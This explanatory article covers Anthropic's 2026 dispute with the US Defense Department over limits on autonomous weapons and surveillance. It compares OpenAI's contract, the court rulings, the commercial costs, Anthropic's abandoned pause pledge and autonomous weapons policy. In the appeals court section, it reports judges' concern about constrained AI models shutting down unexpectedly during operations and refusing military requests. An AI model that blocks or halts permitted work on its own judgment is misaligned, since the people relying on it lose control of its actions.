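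The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract adds little to existing rules, because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. However, the published extract gives a date for a policy only in the sentence about testing, not in the weapons clause.

Providing the model only through the cloud may offer more protection than the agreement's wording. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement doesn't provide. That is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less of one for a weapon with a dependable connection, which could receive its targets from a distant server.

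The surveillance clause is much stronger. OpenAI and the department added it on 2 March, four days after Amodei's statement, and it covers the purchased data he had warned about. It also applies to more than mass surveillance, and the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The clause's main weakness is the word "intentionally", because one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

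OpenAI also kept more technical control than Anthropic ever had, since it can update its filters while the department is using the system. If officials feared that a supplier might block a model during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement gave them more reason to worry than Anthropic's did. They may simply have trusted OpenAI more.

OpenAI opposed the designation of its rival Anthropic and asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, and about 70 employees signed an open letter of solidarity, according to Tom's Hardware. An AI company that drops a limit may therefore face objections from its researchers as well as its customers.

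### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Lin struck down one of the two designations and blocked the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and had raised no supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

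The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any manipulation that could deny the department a product's function, whatever the motive. Anthropic can't alter a model that the department has already installed, but it shapes each new version in training, and the department can't use old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. They found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

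Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered sabotage and deception, not restrictions that a supplier states openly, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree or be designated. The majority's reading might also cover a developer that trains a model to refuse certain military requests, which would make such limits risky for every supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials, including two former national security advisers, supported the request in a brief (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed three similar rulings since 2018. The surviving designation was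 apparently still in force in early December.

### Where the limits ended up

The department had other suppliers. Michael said on 10 September that it had moved about 90% of its classified work away from Anthropic, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Users of Maven, Palantir's military data system, now had models from OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The department finished withdrawing Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026).

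Better performance doesn't seem to have driven the switch. Michael said that users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he was defending his own decision. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that they had used it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the replacement models.

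Anthropic kept both limits, but they no longer apply in the department's classified systems, because Claude isn't used there. OpenAI's contract also bans domestic surveillance, in some ways more broadly. Only Anthropic has kept the unconditional ban on autonomous warfare. OpenAI's ban is conditional, though it is backed by technical measures that could be an adequate replacement. Outsiders can't check whether they are, because the networks are classified and OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract. OpenAI's terms also don't bind xAI, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department's other suppliers never raised such concerns.

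Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced OpenAI's terms. The clause on purchased data addresses one of Amodei's published objections, and OpenAI might not have asked for it if Anthropic had quietly signed.

### What refusing cost

The government tried to drive away Anthropic's other customers, whereas an ordinary customer can withdraw only its own business. The department's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, but the company estimated in court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

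Those billions were a forecast, and Lin blocked most of the measures from 26 March. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The company had a reason to stress these losses because it was asking judges to stop them. In April, the D.C. Circuit had called the harm a "relatively contained risk", according to the ruling quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could hurt its revenue and reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

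Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when it listed on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest stock market listing ever. The company sold about $81 billion of shares, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The whole two-year military agreement would have been worth about a quarter of 1% of the money raised. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

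Anthropic stayed competitive, but its listing doesn't show how much this limit helped or hurt it. Investors valued the whole company, including its sales to programmers and businesses, and nobody knows what they would have paid if Anthropic had kept the military work. Some customers may have chosen Claude because of the refusal. A small company that depended on the department for most of its income could hardly have done the same.

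### The promise that gave way

In February 2026, while resisting the department, Anthropic dropped a different limit, its promise since 2023 to pause the development of more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop alone while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace. Economic models of racing partly support that argument.

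Critics reply that Anthropic is racing too. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because it warns about self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers cited the abandoned promise and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Their criticism has some merit, because a promise that lapses when competitors continue gives them no reason to slow down.

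Anthropic stood to lose much more by pausing than by keeping its military restrictions. Keeping the restrictions meant losing one customer and facing whatever further punishment the courts allowed. A pause would have delayed new models for every customer, and the loss would have grown each month that rivals kept working. Anthropic could also drop its promise to pause without any customer asking it to, and no outsider could stop it.

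On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The delay shows that a leading company will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but it doesn't restore the old promise, because Anthropic chose the delay's length and can end it.

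### Rules for every supplier

If a rule governed how the armed forces use AI, the Defense Department could not avoid it by changing suppliers. The main American policy is the department's own Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, subject to testing and, in many cases, review by senior officials.

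This matters for OpenAI's contract, which forbids the independent direction of autonomous weapons only where some rule requires human control. If "appropriate" judgement can mean a commander's decision to launch a weapon that picks its own targets, the clause may rule out very little. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The department can also rewrite its directive without asking Congress.

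A national rule also doesn't remove competition between armies. If Gwern is right that people get removed wherever they slow a system down, a country that keeps a person involved in each decision will worry about an enemy that doesn't. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that the governments haven't decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

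The experts have two years to produce a draft. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. Under the schedule reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the command should begin work by October 2027, about a year before the experts' draft is due.
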